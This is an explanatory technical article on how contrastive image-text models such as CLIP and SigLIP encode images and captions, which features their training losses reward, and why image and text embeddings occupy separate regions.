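# Interpreting and controlling the features learned by contrastive image-text models

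## How a contrastive image-text model turns pictures and captions into comparable vectors

A contrastive image-text model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so they share one joint embedding space, and their inner product (the sum of the two lists multiplied entry by entry) scores how well a picture and a text fit each other. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Google's SigLIP followed in 2023 with a different training loss. People use these models to search photo collections with a typed query, to sort images into categories without training a new classifier, and to supply the visual input of language models.

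One of OpenAI's CLIP models turns a photograph into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, and nothing in training reserves the twelfth, for example, for colour or any other concept a person could name. Any structure in the embeddings comes from the architecture and the loss, so this section starts with those.

### The image encoder

The CLIP model ViT-L/14 is a large ("L") Vision Transformer ("ViT") that cuts a picture into squares 14 pixels wide. A photograph of a dog on a beach, at 224 by 224 pixels, becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches, each with 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels, three colours). A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 entries, and the network adds to it a second vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. The network also includes a 257th vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part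 of the photograph and starts out the same for every image. The class token's final vector becomes the embedding.

The 257 vectors together make up what researchers call the residual stream, and 24 layers work on it in turn. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, every position computes a set of weights over all positions, summing to one, and adds to its own vector a weighted mix of linearly transformed vectors from the others. Sixteen attention heads do this side by side in each layer, each with its own weights. This is the only way for information about the dog's ear, in one patch, to reach the class token. The second step is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that takes each position's vector by itself and adds its output to it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the two steps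 as

$$\hat Z^{l} = \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}) + \hat Z^{l}$$

where $Z^l$ holds all the vectors after layer $l$ and MSA is the attention step with all its heads. (The equations leave out some rescaling, known as layer normalisation.)

The attention and MLP steps only add to a token's vector, so the class token's final vector is the sum of its starting value, 24 contributions from attention and 24 from MLPs. This lets researchers split an embedding into these parts and examine each one.

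After the last layer, a learned matrix maps the class token's 1,024 entries to 768, and the model divides the resulting vector by its length. Every embedding then has length one, so the inner product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Newer encoders differ mostly in how they combine many patch vectors into one. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) omit the class token and use attention pooling, a final attention step that forms one weighted mix of all the patches. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) also use attention pooling but keep the class token as one of the inputs, which they found important for small models.

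### The text encoder

The caption "a dog on a beach" goes through a second transformer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the steps. Software lowercases the text, splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds a marker at each end. Text longer than 76 tokens does not fit. Each token becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through 12 layers of attention and MLP steps, as on the image side.

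The attention differs only in that each position can draw on just itself and the positions before it, so only the end marker can combine information from the whole caption. The model normalises the end marker's vector, maps it linearly into the same 768 dimensions and scales it to length one.

This kind of model, called a dual encoder, uses two networks with no shared weights to encode image and text separately, and compares them only by an inner product. This design makes search take very little computation. A photo service can embed ten million pictures once, then answer each new query with one pass through the text encoder and ten million inner products. However, the image encoder has to produce each picture's 768 numbers before anyone has typed the query.

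### The softmax loss, with numbers

OpenAI's researchers chose the contrastive loss because models learned quickly with it. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption. Radford and colleagues report that a much simpler model, which predicted only which words occur and ignored their order, learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times as quickly. Replacing word prediction with matching, in which the model gets a batch of images and captions and must pair each image with its caption, sped up learning by another factor of four.

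Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption, $N$ for the number of pairs in the batch and $t$ for the logit scale, a learned number that multiplies every similarity. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is a softmax over captions, which gives the probability that image $i$ goes with its own caption and not with another in the batch. The second reverses the roles and takes a softmax over images for one caption, which is why the loss is called symmetric.

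A batch of three pairs shows what it does. Suppose the cosine similarities are these (the numbers are invented, for easy arithmetic):

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog on a sofa" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog on a beach | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| photo of a dog on a sofa | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| photo of a red bus | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With a logit scale of 20, the first row becomes 6, 5 and 2. Exponentiating gives 403.4, 148.4 and 7.4, which add up to 559.2. Dividing each by this sum gives the beach photo a probability of 0.72 for its own caption, 0.27 for the sofa caption and 0.01 for the bus caption. Its loss is −log 0.72, or 0.33. The probability of the correct caption is 0.87 for the sofa photo (loss 0.14) and 0.98 for the bus photo (loss 0.02), so the average loss over the rows is 0.165. The same calculation down the columns gives the three captions probabilities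 of 0.87, 0.73 and 0.96 for their own photos, with an average loss of 0.166. The loss for the batch is the mean of the row and column averages, about 0.165.

Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the loss. For a softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to each scaled similarity is the caption's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct caption and 0 for the others. In the beach photo's row, the slopes are −0.28 for the correct caption, +0.27 for the sofa caption and +0.01 for the bus caption. Of the two wrong captions, training therefore mainly lowers the sofa caption's similarity, because the bus caption's is already so low that reducing it further would barely change the loss.

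The logit scale controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Cosines cannot exceed 1, so without a multiplier the softmax would give the captions nearly equal probabilities. At a scale of 1, the beach photo's own caption gets a probability of 0.36, barely above chance. At a scale of 100, the same three similarities give it 0.993. Radford and colleagues started the scale at about 14 and let training adjust it, with a ceiling of 100 because higher values made training unstable. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions, and each batch contained over a billion mismatched pairs.

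### The sigmoid loss

A softmax probability depends on everything else in the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed that dependence. Their model, SigLIP, treats every combination of an image and a caption as its own yes-or-no question:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and −1 if they do not, and $b$ is a learned bias added to every score.

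If training produces a scale of 100 and a bias of −27, the beach photo's own caption scores 100 × 0.30 − 27 = 3, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.95. The sofa caption scores −2, a probability of 0.12. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because the sigmoid scores each image-caption pair separately. If a fourth caption, "a dog by the sea", is added to the batch, also with a similarity of 0.30, the correct caption's probability under the softmax (at the earlier scale of 20) drops from 0.72 to 0.42, while its probability under the sigmoid stays at 0.95.

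Both losses treat every caption from another pair as wrong, so training will push the beach photo away from "a dog by the sea" even though that caption describes it accurately. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect but still use it.

The model needs the bias because mismatched pairs vastly outnumber matched ones. A batch of 16,384 pairs contains about 268 million wrong combinations. Without a bias, an untrained model would give each of them a probability near one half, and the first training steps would mostly correct that large error. Zhai and colleagues start the scale at 10 and the bias at −10, so a pair with zero similarity begins with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, roughly the true share of matches in a batch that size. In their test, this bias raised ImageNet accuracy modestly, from 62.0% to 63.0%, while a bias that started at zero gave 61.7%.

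Their batch-size experiments mattered more in practice. The sigmoid loss clearly beat the softmax in batches under 16,000. SigLIP did best at 32,000, whereas the softmax needed 98,000 to reach its peak, which was no better. When they left out most of the mismatched pairs, keeping only the hardest ones nearly preserved the model's quality, while keeping only the easiest did not work at all. The arithmetic of the beach photo also suggests that a model learns little from telling a dog from a bus once it can do so.

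### Classification by comparing prompts

The trained model can classify images even though neither loss involves a fixed list of categories. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and buses, one writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", embeds the prompts and each photograph, and picks the prompt whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier, with one row per prompt.

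The softmax probabilities only compare the prompts on the list, so they can't show that none of them fits the image. With similarities of 0.27 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.15 for bus, and a scale of 100, the softmax gives "dog" 95%. If "dog" is removed from the list, "cat" gets more than 99.9% for the same photograph. A sigmoid model could in principle do better because it scores each pair separately, but people typically apply a softmax over the classes to SigLIP's scores too, as *BiCLIP* (2026) notes, and the bias then cancels out.

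Wording also affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" alone gives the text encoder no way to distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by using the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. It was weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and spotting tumours in tissue samples.

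### The encoders in use in late 2026

CLIP's design is still in use. *When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026) calls contrastive pretraining of dual encoders the dominant approach to learning visual representations that transfer between tasks, and extends the sigmoid recipe to video and sound with a single shared encoder. Three model families matter most for still images.

SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, comes in four sizes, with vision encoders of 86 million to a billion parameters. Its training data cover 109 languages, though 90% of the pairs come from English pages. Tschannen and colleagues kept the contrastive sigmoid loss and added a decoder that learns to write captions and locate the objects named in them. For the last fifth of training, they also added two losses that improve the individual patch vectors. At the large size, SigLIP 2 scores 82.5% on zero-shot ImageNet, compared with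 75.5% for the original CLIP.

Meta's Perception Encoder is based on the opposite view, that careful contrastive training is enough. Bolya and colleagues found strong features for reading text, answering questions and estimating depth in the model's middle layers, not at its output. They therefore released extra versions, one for use with language models and one for spatial tasks, in which further training moves those features to the output. MetaCLIP 2, also from Meta, stays as close as possible to the original CLIP but changes the data. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it on captions from across the world, using lists of concepts in more than 300 languages. The non-English data lowered accuracy in English in a ViT-L/14 but raised it in the next size up, ViT-H/14, from 80.5% to 81.3% on ImageNet. A more recent variant, *CLIP-FMoE* (2026), is a mixture of experts, in which different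 inputs pass through different sub-networks.

Contrastive encoders still have a clear lead in retrieval. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) presents GenLIP, an image encoder trained to generate captions, and compares it with the contrastive encoder SigLIP 2 on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs. Given a caption, SigLIP 2 ranked the right photograph first 85.3% of the time, while GenLIP, at the same size, did so 69.2% of the time. Given a photograph, SigLIP 2 ranked a right caption first 95.9% of the time and GenLIP 57.0%.

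The third use of a contrastive image-text model, after retrieval and classification, is to provide visual input to a language model. Developers usually drop the text encoder, take the image encoder's patch vectors from before the pooling step, and train a small network to feed them to the language model. Xia and Liu (2026) said of such vision-language models (VLMs), in the university lecture *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, that "the vision encoder controls what a VLM can see".

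All these uses rely on vectors that people cannot read. When a search engine ranks one photograph above another, the only explanation available is a higher cosine similarity. A classifier may also be right for a bad reason. The standard test for this is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that places land birds and water birds on both matching and mismatched backgrounds. The CLIP classifier that Gandelsman and colleagues examined was right 48% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. Removing the attention heads that carried background information raised this to 73%, which they could do only because they had worked out what those heads did.

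When an image encoder is joined to a language model, its usual scores are a poor guide to what its vectors contain. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined each of 70 vision encoders to three small language models. They checked whether the combined models did better when a linear classifier could label images more accurately from the encoder's vectors. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An encoder can do well at naming objects and still leave out information that the language model needs.

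### Terms for what is inside

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "contains water". Researchers often look for a feature as a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more of the property is present. In the joint embedding space, the embedding of a text already provides such a direction. For example, the inner product of an image's embedding with the embedding of "a snowy landscape" roughly measures how snowy the picture is.

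Many neurons, meaning single coordinates inside an MLP, respond to more than one feature. A neuron that responds to both lemons and church towers is polysemantic, while one that responds only to lemons is monosemantic. Sparse autoencoders are meant to extract monosemantic units from polysemantic neurons by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

To test whether a model's activations contain some piece of information, researchers freeze the model and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations. If a probe on CLIP's embeddings can separate indoor from outdoor photographs, the embeddings contain that distinction. Radford and colleagues ran probes on many data sets and found that zero-shot classification mostly fell 10 to 25 points short of a probe trained on the full training data. This suggests that the image embeddings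 contain a good deal of information that zero-shot prompting does not recover. However, a probe cannot show that the model uses this information.

Ablation addresses that second question by replacing a component's output with zero, or with its average over many images, and measuring what gets worse. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated every MLP contribution to the class token's sum at once in a ViT-L/14 from the open-source project OpenCLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%, whereas ablating the last four attention layers made accuracy collapse. The MLPs may still be necessary, because the experiment removed only what they add directly to the output and kept what they pass on to later attention layers.

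## Which features the training objective rewards

If the two encoders could assign any score to any image-caption pair, a known scoring rule would minimize the softmax loss. This rule shows how much a model gains by representing a given detail of an image. Real models don't reach the minimum, and a few easy clues often provide most of the possible reduction in loss.

### The ideal score

Take an image $x$ and a batch of $N$ captions. Someone wrote one of them for this image, so it comes from $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of captions that people write for such an image. The others come from $p(y)$, the distribution of captions in general. The probability that caption $j$ is the right one is then

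$$P(j)=\frac{p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}{\sum_{k}p(y_k\mid x)/p(y_k)}$$

The loss is lowest when the model's softmax gives exactly these probabilities, which happens when the scaled similarity equals the logarithm of the ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, plus a constant that cancels out. The other half of the loss, which picks an image for a caption, leads to the same ratio. The ideal score is therefore

$$g^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

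The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of image and caption, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates this result for CLIP's symmetric loss in the limit of very large batches.

Suppose "a dog on a beach" is one in 100,000 captions overall, but one in 50 captions for photographs like the beach photo. The ratio of the second frequency to the first is 2,000, and its natural logarithm is 7.6. "Nice picture" might be equally common for all photographs, which gives a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0. At a logit scale of 100, the first caption's cosine similarity with the photo should be 0.076 higher than the second's.

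Now put a red collar on the dog. If captions never mention collars, and the collar's colour has no connection with anything they do mention, then $p(y\mid x)$ is the same for a red collar as for a blue one. So is the ideal score, for every possible caption, and a model that represents the collar has no lower loss than one that ignores it. (If dogs mostly wear red collars at Christmas, the collar helps to predict the word "Christmas" and becomes worth representing.)

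The model can still encode the collar at the optimum, which fixes only the inner products between image and caption embeddings. Two image embeddings can differ in a direction perpendicular to every text embedding without changing those inner products. If the collar is encoded in such a direction, a linear probe might find it in the image embedding, but a text prompt could not.

The sigmoid loss has nearly the same optimum, the pointwise mutual information minus $\log(N-1)$, where the subtracted term accounts for the $N-1$ wrong captions per image. For 16,384 pairs, $-\log(N-1)$ is about −9.7, close to SigLIP's starting bias of −10.

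No actual model reaches the optimum, because an inner product of two 768-number vectors can't reproduce an arbitrary table of scores over millions of images and captions. Uesaka and colleagues therefore propose replacing each vector with a weighted set of points. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) questions whether mutual information explains why contrastive features are useful. In image-only training, where each pair consists of two altered copies of one picture, closer approximations of mutual information have not produced better representations. This objection about feature quality doesn't affect the argument about the collar, which depends only on captions being the same with and without it.

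### Recovering what image and caption share

A stronger kind of result concerns identifiability, which is whether a learner that sees only the data can recover the hidden quantities that produced them. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, start from a model of how an image $x_1$ and a text $x_2$ come about:

$$x_1=f_1(c,s,m_1),\qquad x_2=f_2(c,\tilde s,m_2)$$

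The image and text share the same content $c$. The style $s$ also affects both, but the text may get an altered version, $\tilde s$. Each remaining variable affects only one of the two. For example, $m_1$ might be the lighting in the image and $m_2$ the phrasing of the text.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are smooth and invertible, so an image determines its hidden variables exactly, and so does a text. All the variables are continuous. In each pair a random subset of the style variables changes, and every style variable has some chance of being in that subset. The encoders $g_1$ and $g_2$ output exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, and they reach the global minimum of a large-batch stand-in for the contrastive loss:

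$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\rVert-\tfrac12\big(H(g_1(x_1))+H(g_2(x_2))\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the embeddings spread out.

Daunhawer and colleagues prove that such encoders "block-identify" the content, meaning that each embedding equals $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$ and so contains everything about the content and nothing else. The two terms of the objective show why. If an embedding depended on style, it would fail to match its partner whenever the style changed, and the first term would rise. If it left out part of the content, it could not spread out fully, and the entropy would fall.

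The theorem guarantees only that the content is recovered as a block, so it gives no reason to expect individual coordinates of the embedding to be interpretable. If the content consists of an object's shape and position, for example, the function $h$ may mix the two in any invertible way, and no single coordinate has to represent shape.

Daunhawer and colleagues tested it on rendered images paired with texts. Each image showed one coloured object, lit by a spotlight, in front of a coloured background. The texts always gave the object's shape and rough position. They also named its colour, but the names came from a palette that varied at random, so colour counted as style. The object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour appeared only in the images. The texts also varied among five kinds of phrasing.

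Embeddings with more than three or four dimensions encoded shape and position well. Embeddings of any size encoded little about rotation, spotlight or background. They also encoded object colour when they had enough dimensions, partly because the data linked colour to position. A classifier could recover the phrasing from the text embeddings 48 to 80% of the time, which the theorem does not predict. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being a discrete variable.

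CLIP has 768 dimensions and nobody knows how many content variables its data contain, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to it. The experiment suggests that the model tends to learn anything the image and text share, even when they share it unreliably, and mostly doesn't learn what only the image shows. This looser rule also fits the ideal score better than the theorem does.

### Captions that omit things or get them wrong

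In real data, nobody decides in advance what information captions share with their images. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore models how images are captioned. Every image shows a set of semantic variables, such as shape, size and colour. Selection bias occurs when the caption omits some of these variables, and perturbation bias occurs when it gets some of the remaining ones wrong, such as by calling a black cat red.

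Using the same stand-in for the loss, Cai and colleagues prove that the embeddings at the optimum depend only on the variables that captions mention and never misdescribe. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not change this, because the optimum depends on how captions relate to images, not on the number of pairs. They prove only local recovery of these variables, so two quite different scenes could still share an embedding. They also acknowledge that the stand-in may not have the same minima as the actual contrastive loss.

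In simulations with ten independent variables, a small network could predict the correctly captioned variables from the embeddings almost perfectly (an $R^2$, or share of variance explained, near 1) and the omitted ones hardly at all (near 0). When the variables depended on each other, some of the omitted ones became partly predictable. Photographs of real objects with artificial captions gave similar results. When Cai and colleagues replaced a factor's value in the caption with a random one 90% of the time, classifiers predicted that factor poorly from the image embedding.

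The theorem's sharp division between features the encoders keep and features they discard depends on the encoders having no spare capacity. Mutual information changes gradually with how reliably captions describe a feature. A colour that captions get right half the time still shifts $p(y\mid x)$, so the ideal score reflects it, though more weakly than a colour that captions always get right.

Actual web captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Cai and colleagues counted mentions of 146 visual concepts in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. The average colour appeared in 2.16% of captions and the average object in 1.63%, but the average kind of photo editing in only 0.0118%. Two OpenCLIP models trained on these pairs were better at telling animals or objects apart than at telling emotions or character traits apart, which captions seldom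 mention. That fits the theory, but emotions are also harder to see than animals, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. (The surplus of information on the image side is also one proposed cause of the modality gap, the separation of image embeddings from text embeddings.)

In the simulations, leaving variables out of the captions improved classification when those variables shifted between training and testing, because the embeddings no longer depended on them. Anyone who writes or filters captions therefore has some control over which features a model learns.

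### Why learning stops early

The optimum describes training that never ends, with a perfect network. In practice the gradient often fades long before that. For image $i$, write $s_{ii}$ for the similarity to its own caption, $s_{ij}$ for the similarity to wrong caption $j$, $p_{ij}$ for the softmax probability of that wrong caption and $t$ for the logit scale. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the slope of the loss, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, add an upper bound on the probability:

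$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=t\,p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}\le e^{-t\,(s_{ii}-s_{ij})}$$

With a logit scale of 100 and a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity over the wrong caption, the bound is $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, and the slope is at most 0.67. If the two captions were tied and there were no others, the slope would be 50. A lead of 0.05 therefore reduces the slope that separates them by almost 99%, and at a lead of 0.10 the slope is below 0.005. The slope on the correct caption shrinks at the same rate, because it equals the sum of the slopes on the wrong ones.

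With a larger batch, the correct caption needs a larger lead. If all 32,767 wrong captions trailed by the same amount, the lead would have to be 0.15 for the correct caption to reach a probability of 99%. But most captions in a random batch describe something unrelated and trail by more than that, so only the few closest wrong captions matter. If "dog" and "beach" are enough to pick the photo out of its batch, the model gets almost no gradient for learning the breed. To get a stronger one, it would need a batch with a labrador on one beach and a poodle on another. Even fewer batches contain two captions that differ only in which object is red and which is blue. This is one reason the loss rewards binding so little.

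Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the scale by continuing to train OpenAI's ViT-B/16 for one pass over three million captioned web images, in batches of 1,024. At a scale of about 14, where a mismatched pair with a similarity 0.05 below the correct pair's still strongly affects the loss, average zero-shot accuracy on 12 data sets fell from 61.82% to 57.90%. At a scale of 100, it rose to 62.90%. Their explanation is that training at the high scale corrects only the pairs that the model has trouble telling apart. Consistent with this, training with the contrastive loss alone barely changed how well linear probes performed on the image embeddings.

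In image-only training, *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that measured gradients shrank roughly in proportion to one minus the cosine similarity of the matched pair. The loss can also concentrate too heavily on close rivals. When Wang and Liu trained a model with the limiting form of the loss, which counts only the nearest rival, the model learned nothing useful.

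### Planted shortcuts

If learning stops once pairs are easy to tell apart, a model with one very easy clue should learn little else. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added such a clue to Flickr30K and MS-COCO, two collections with five captions per image. They gave each image its own number, pasted it onto the image as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each caption. They then used these pairs to fine-tune CLIP and to train VSE++, a smaller dual encoder, from scratch.

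With the numbers present at test time, both models matched images and captions perfectly. The table gives results on ordinary test images and captions, without the numbers. Each score is the sum of six retrieval percentages, so the maximum is 600. The percentages measure how often a correct match is among the first 1, 5 or 10 results, both when searching for captions with an image and when searching for images with a caption.

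| | Ordinary training | Numbers planted | Planted, with latent target decoding | Planted, with implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30K | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ learned the numbers and almost nothing else. CLIP did worse after fine-tuning than before, so it lost features it already had. When Bleeker and colleagues put numbers on only the images or only the captions, where they can't help with matching, CLIP's scores did not drop, so the digits did not cause the loss by covering up part of the picture. They also tried numbers that several pairs in a batch could share. The more distinct numbers there were, the more the models relied on them and the worse the models did when the numbers were removed.

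The last two columns show the proposed remedies. Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which the model must use its own caption embedding to reconstruct a separate language model's embedding of the caption. This penalises a text encoder that keeps only the number. Implicit feature modification perturbs the similarity scores during training to weaken whichever features the model is currently using to tell pairs apart. It helped CLIP more than latent target decoding did, but it didn't help VSE++, which had no other features to use. Neither remedy restored any model to its score from ordinary training.

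Saturation explains the VSE++ results well. Either the numbers or the ordinary content was enough to match most images with their captions, and the network learned the numbers first, which left hardly any gradient for learning the content. Saturation explains the damage to CLIP less well. One possible reason for that damage is that embeddings have a fixed length, so a strong number feature leaves less of that length for other features.

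Bleeker and colleagues also offer a proof that contrastive training on images with several captions can never produce an embedding with all the information in those captions. The proof assumes that training strips the image embedding down to what a single caption mentions. But the ideal score isn't limited in this way. If one caption in five mentions that a car is red, redness changes $p(y\mid x)$ and belongs in the score. The experiment is better evidence than the proof, and it shows that training fails to reach the optimum.

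*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) lists several earlier studies in which contrastive models dropped useful features even though the images had nothing as blatant as a unique number on each one. This problem is known as feature suppression.

### Variety in the training data

Shortcuts can also come from the mix of training images. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models from scratch on mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. They asked whether a model that has seen photographs of dogs, and sketches of other things, can recognise a sketch of a dog. The test classes were the same throughout, and these are the results for sketches:

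| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, and sketches of some classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of some classes | 28.1% |
| The same, but with sketches only of classes that are not answer options | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3% |

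Variety of style helped a great deal, but adding sketches of some classes did slight harm. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to classify every sketch as one of the classes they had seen sketched, which causes errors when those classes are among the possible answers. Replacing these sketches with sketches of unrelated things raised accuracy by almost nine points, which supports that explanation.

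The models generalised poorly to doodles with every training mixture. One model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Kempf and colleagues first blamed the captions, half of which named the style, since a caption like "a quickdraw of a dog" rewards the model for keeping doodles apart from other pictures of dogs. Removing the style from all the captions moved the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%. The network still processed doodles differently, activating different neurons for them than for other images of the same class.

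These models were trained on at most about ten million images, far fewer than OpenAI's. The pattern held for three base data sets, three kinds of image encoder and the sigmoid loss.

### How hierarchy passes from images to text

Captions also vary in how general they are. People may describe the same photograph with "labrador", "dog" or "animal". *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that this variation is enough to give text embeddings a hierarchy, even though the loss does not specify one.

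They define a property called hierarchical angular separation. It holds if every concept's embedding has a higher cosine similarity to each concept below it in the hierarchy than to any concept on another branch, so that "dog" is closer to "labrador" than to "cat". To measure violations for "dog", they take its least similar descendant and count what percentage of concepts on other branches are at least as similar to "dog". (In the measurements they used a percentile of the descendants' similarities as the threshold, to limit the influence of outliers.)

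The hierarchy came from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and the images from ImageNet. Averaging the images of each concept gave these violation rates, next to the rates after randomly shuffling the hierarchy:

| | Violations | With a shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

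Some hierarchy is thus present in the pixels themselves, and an untrained image encoder preserves it. But an untrained text encoder had many violations at every level of the hierarchy, while trained ones had few.

For the proof, Nguyen and colleagues hold the image embeddings fixed and let each concept's text embedding be any vector at all, with a penalty on its length. Each image's caption names its exact category or something above it. The caption "dog" therefore goes with photographs of labradors, corgis and so on, and the loss pulls its embedding towards their average. With a simplified, linear contrastive loss, the best text embedding for concept $k$ is, apart from noise,

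$$a_k\propto\mu_k-\xi_k\,\mu_{\text{root}}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of the images under concept $k$, $\mu_{\text{root}}$ is the average over all images and $\xi_k$ is a number that depends on how common the caption is. If the noise and the subtracted term are small enough, the text embeddings keep every ordering that holds by a clear margin among the images. The percentage of text violations for a concept is then at most the percentage of image violations and near-violations.

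The same holds for CLIP's softmax loss if the length penalty is strong enough. In synthetic tests, the hierarchy also carried over with much weaker penalties. As the theory predicts, the hierarchy depended on the captions. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled which images the general captions were paired with, without changing how often each caption appeared, violations of the hierarchy rose substantially.

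Within the model, the proof shows that concepts that no caption names all end up with the same text embedding, however different their images are. It does not cover real training, which updates both encoders together, or explain why pixels contain a hierarchy.

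## Why image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions

The contrastive loss pulls each picture towards its own caption, so one might expect the two embeddings to end up close together. In practice they stay far apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions from MS-COCO with CLIP. All the images lay in one region of the joint embedding space and all the captions in another. Models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences showed the same separation. The modality gap, as they named it, is the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

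$$\vec g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

For CLIP, this vector had a length of 0.82, out of a maximum of 2 because every embedding has length one. Matching images and captions are also far apart. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.33 between COCO images and their captions, an angle of about 70 degrees.

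### Why the loss tolerates a gap

Suppose we add the same vector $d$ to every image embedding. The similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ changes from $x_i\cdot y_j$ to $x_i\cdot y_j+d\cdot y_j$. If $d$ is perpendicular to all the differences between captions, then $d\cdot y_j$ is the same number $c$ for every caption, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{t(x_i\cdot y_j+c)}}{\sum_k e^{t(x_i\cdot y_k+c)}}=\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}{\sum_k e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_k}}$$

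The beach photo's similarities to its three captions were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. If a shift lowers each by 0.20, to 0.10, 0.05 and −0.10, the correct caption still gets a probability of 0.72. The same is true when a caption is compared with the images, so a gap along a direction in which neither images nor captions vary doesn't change the loss.

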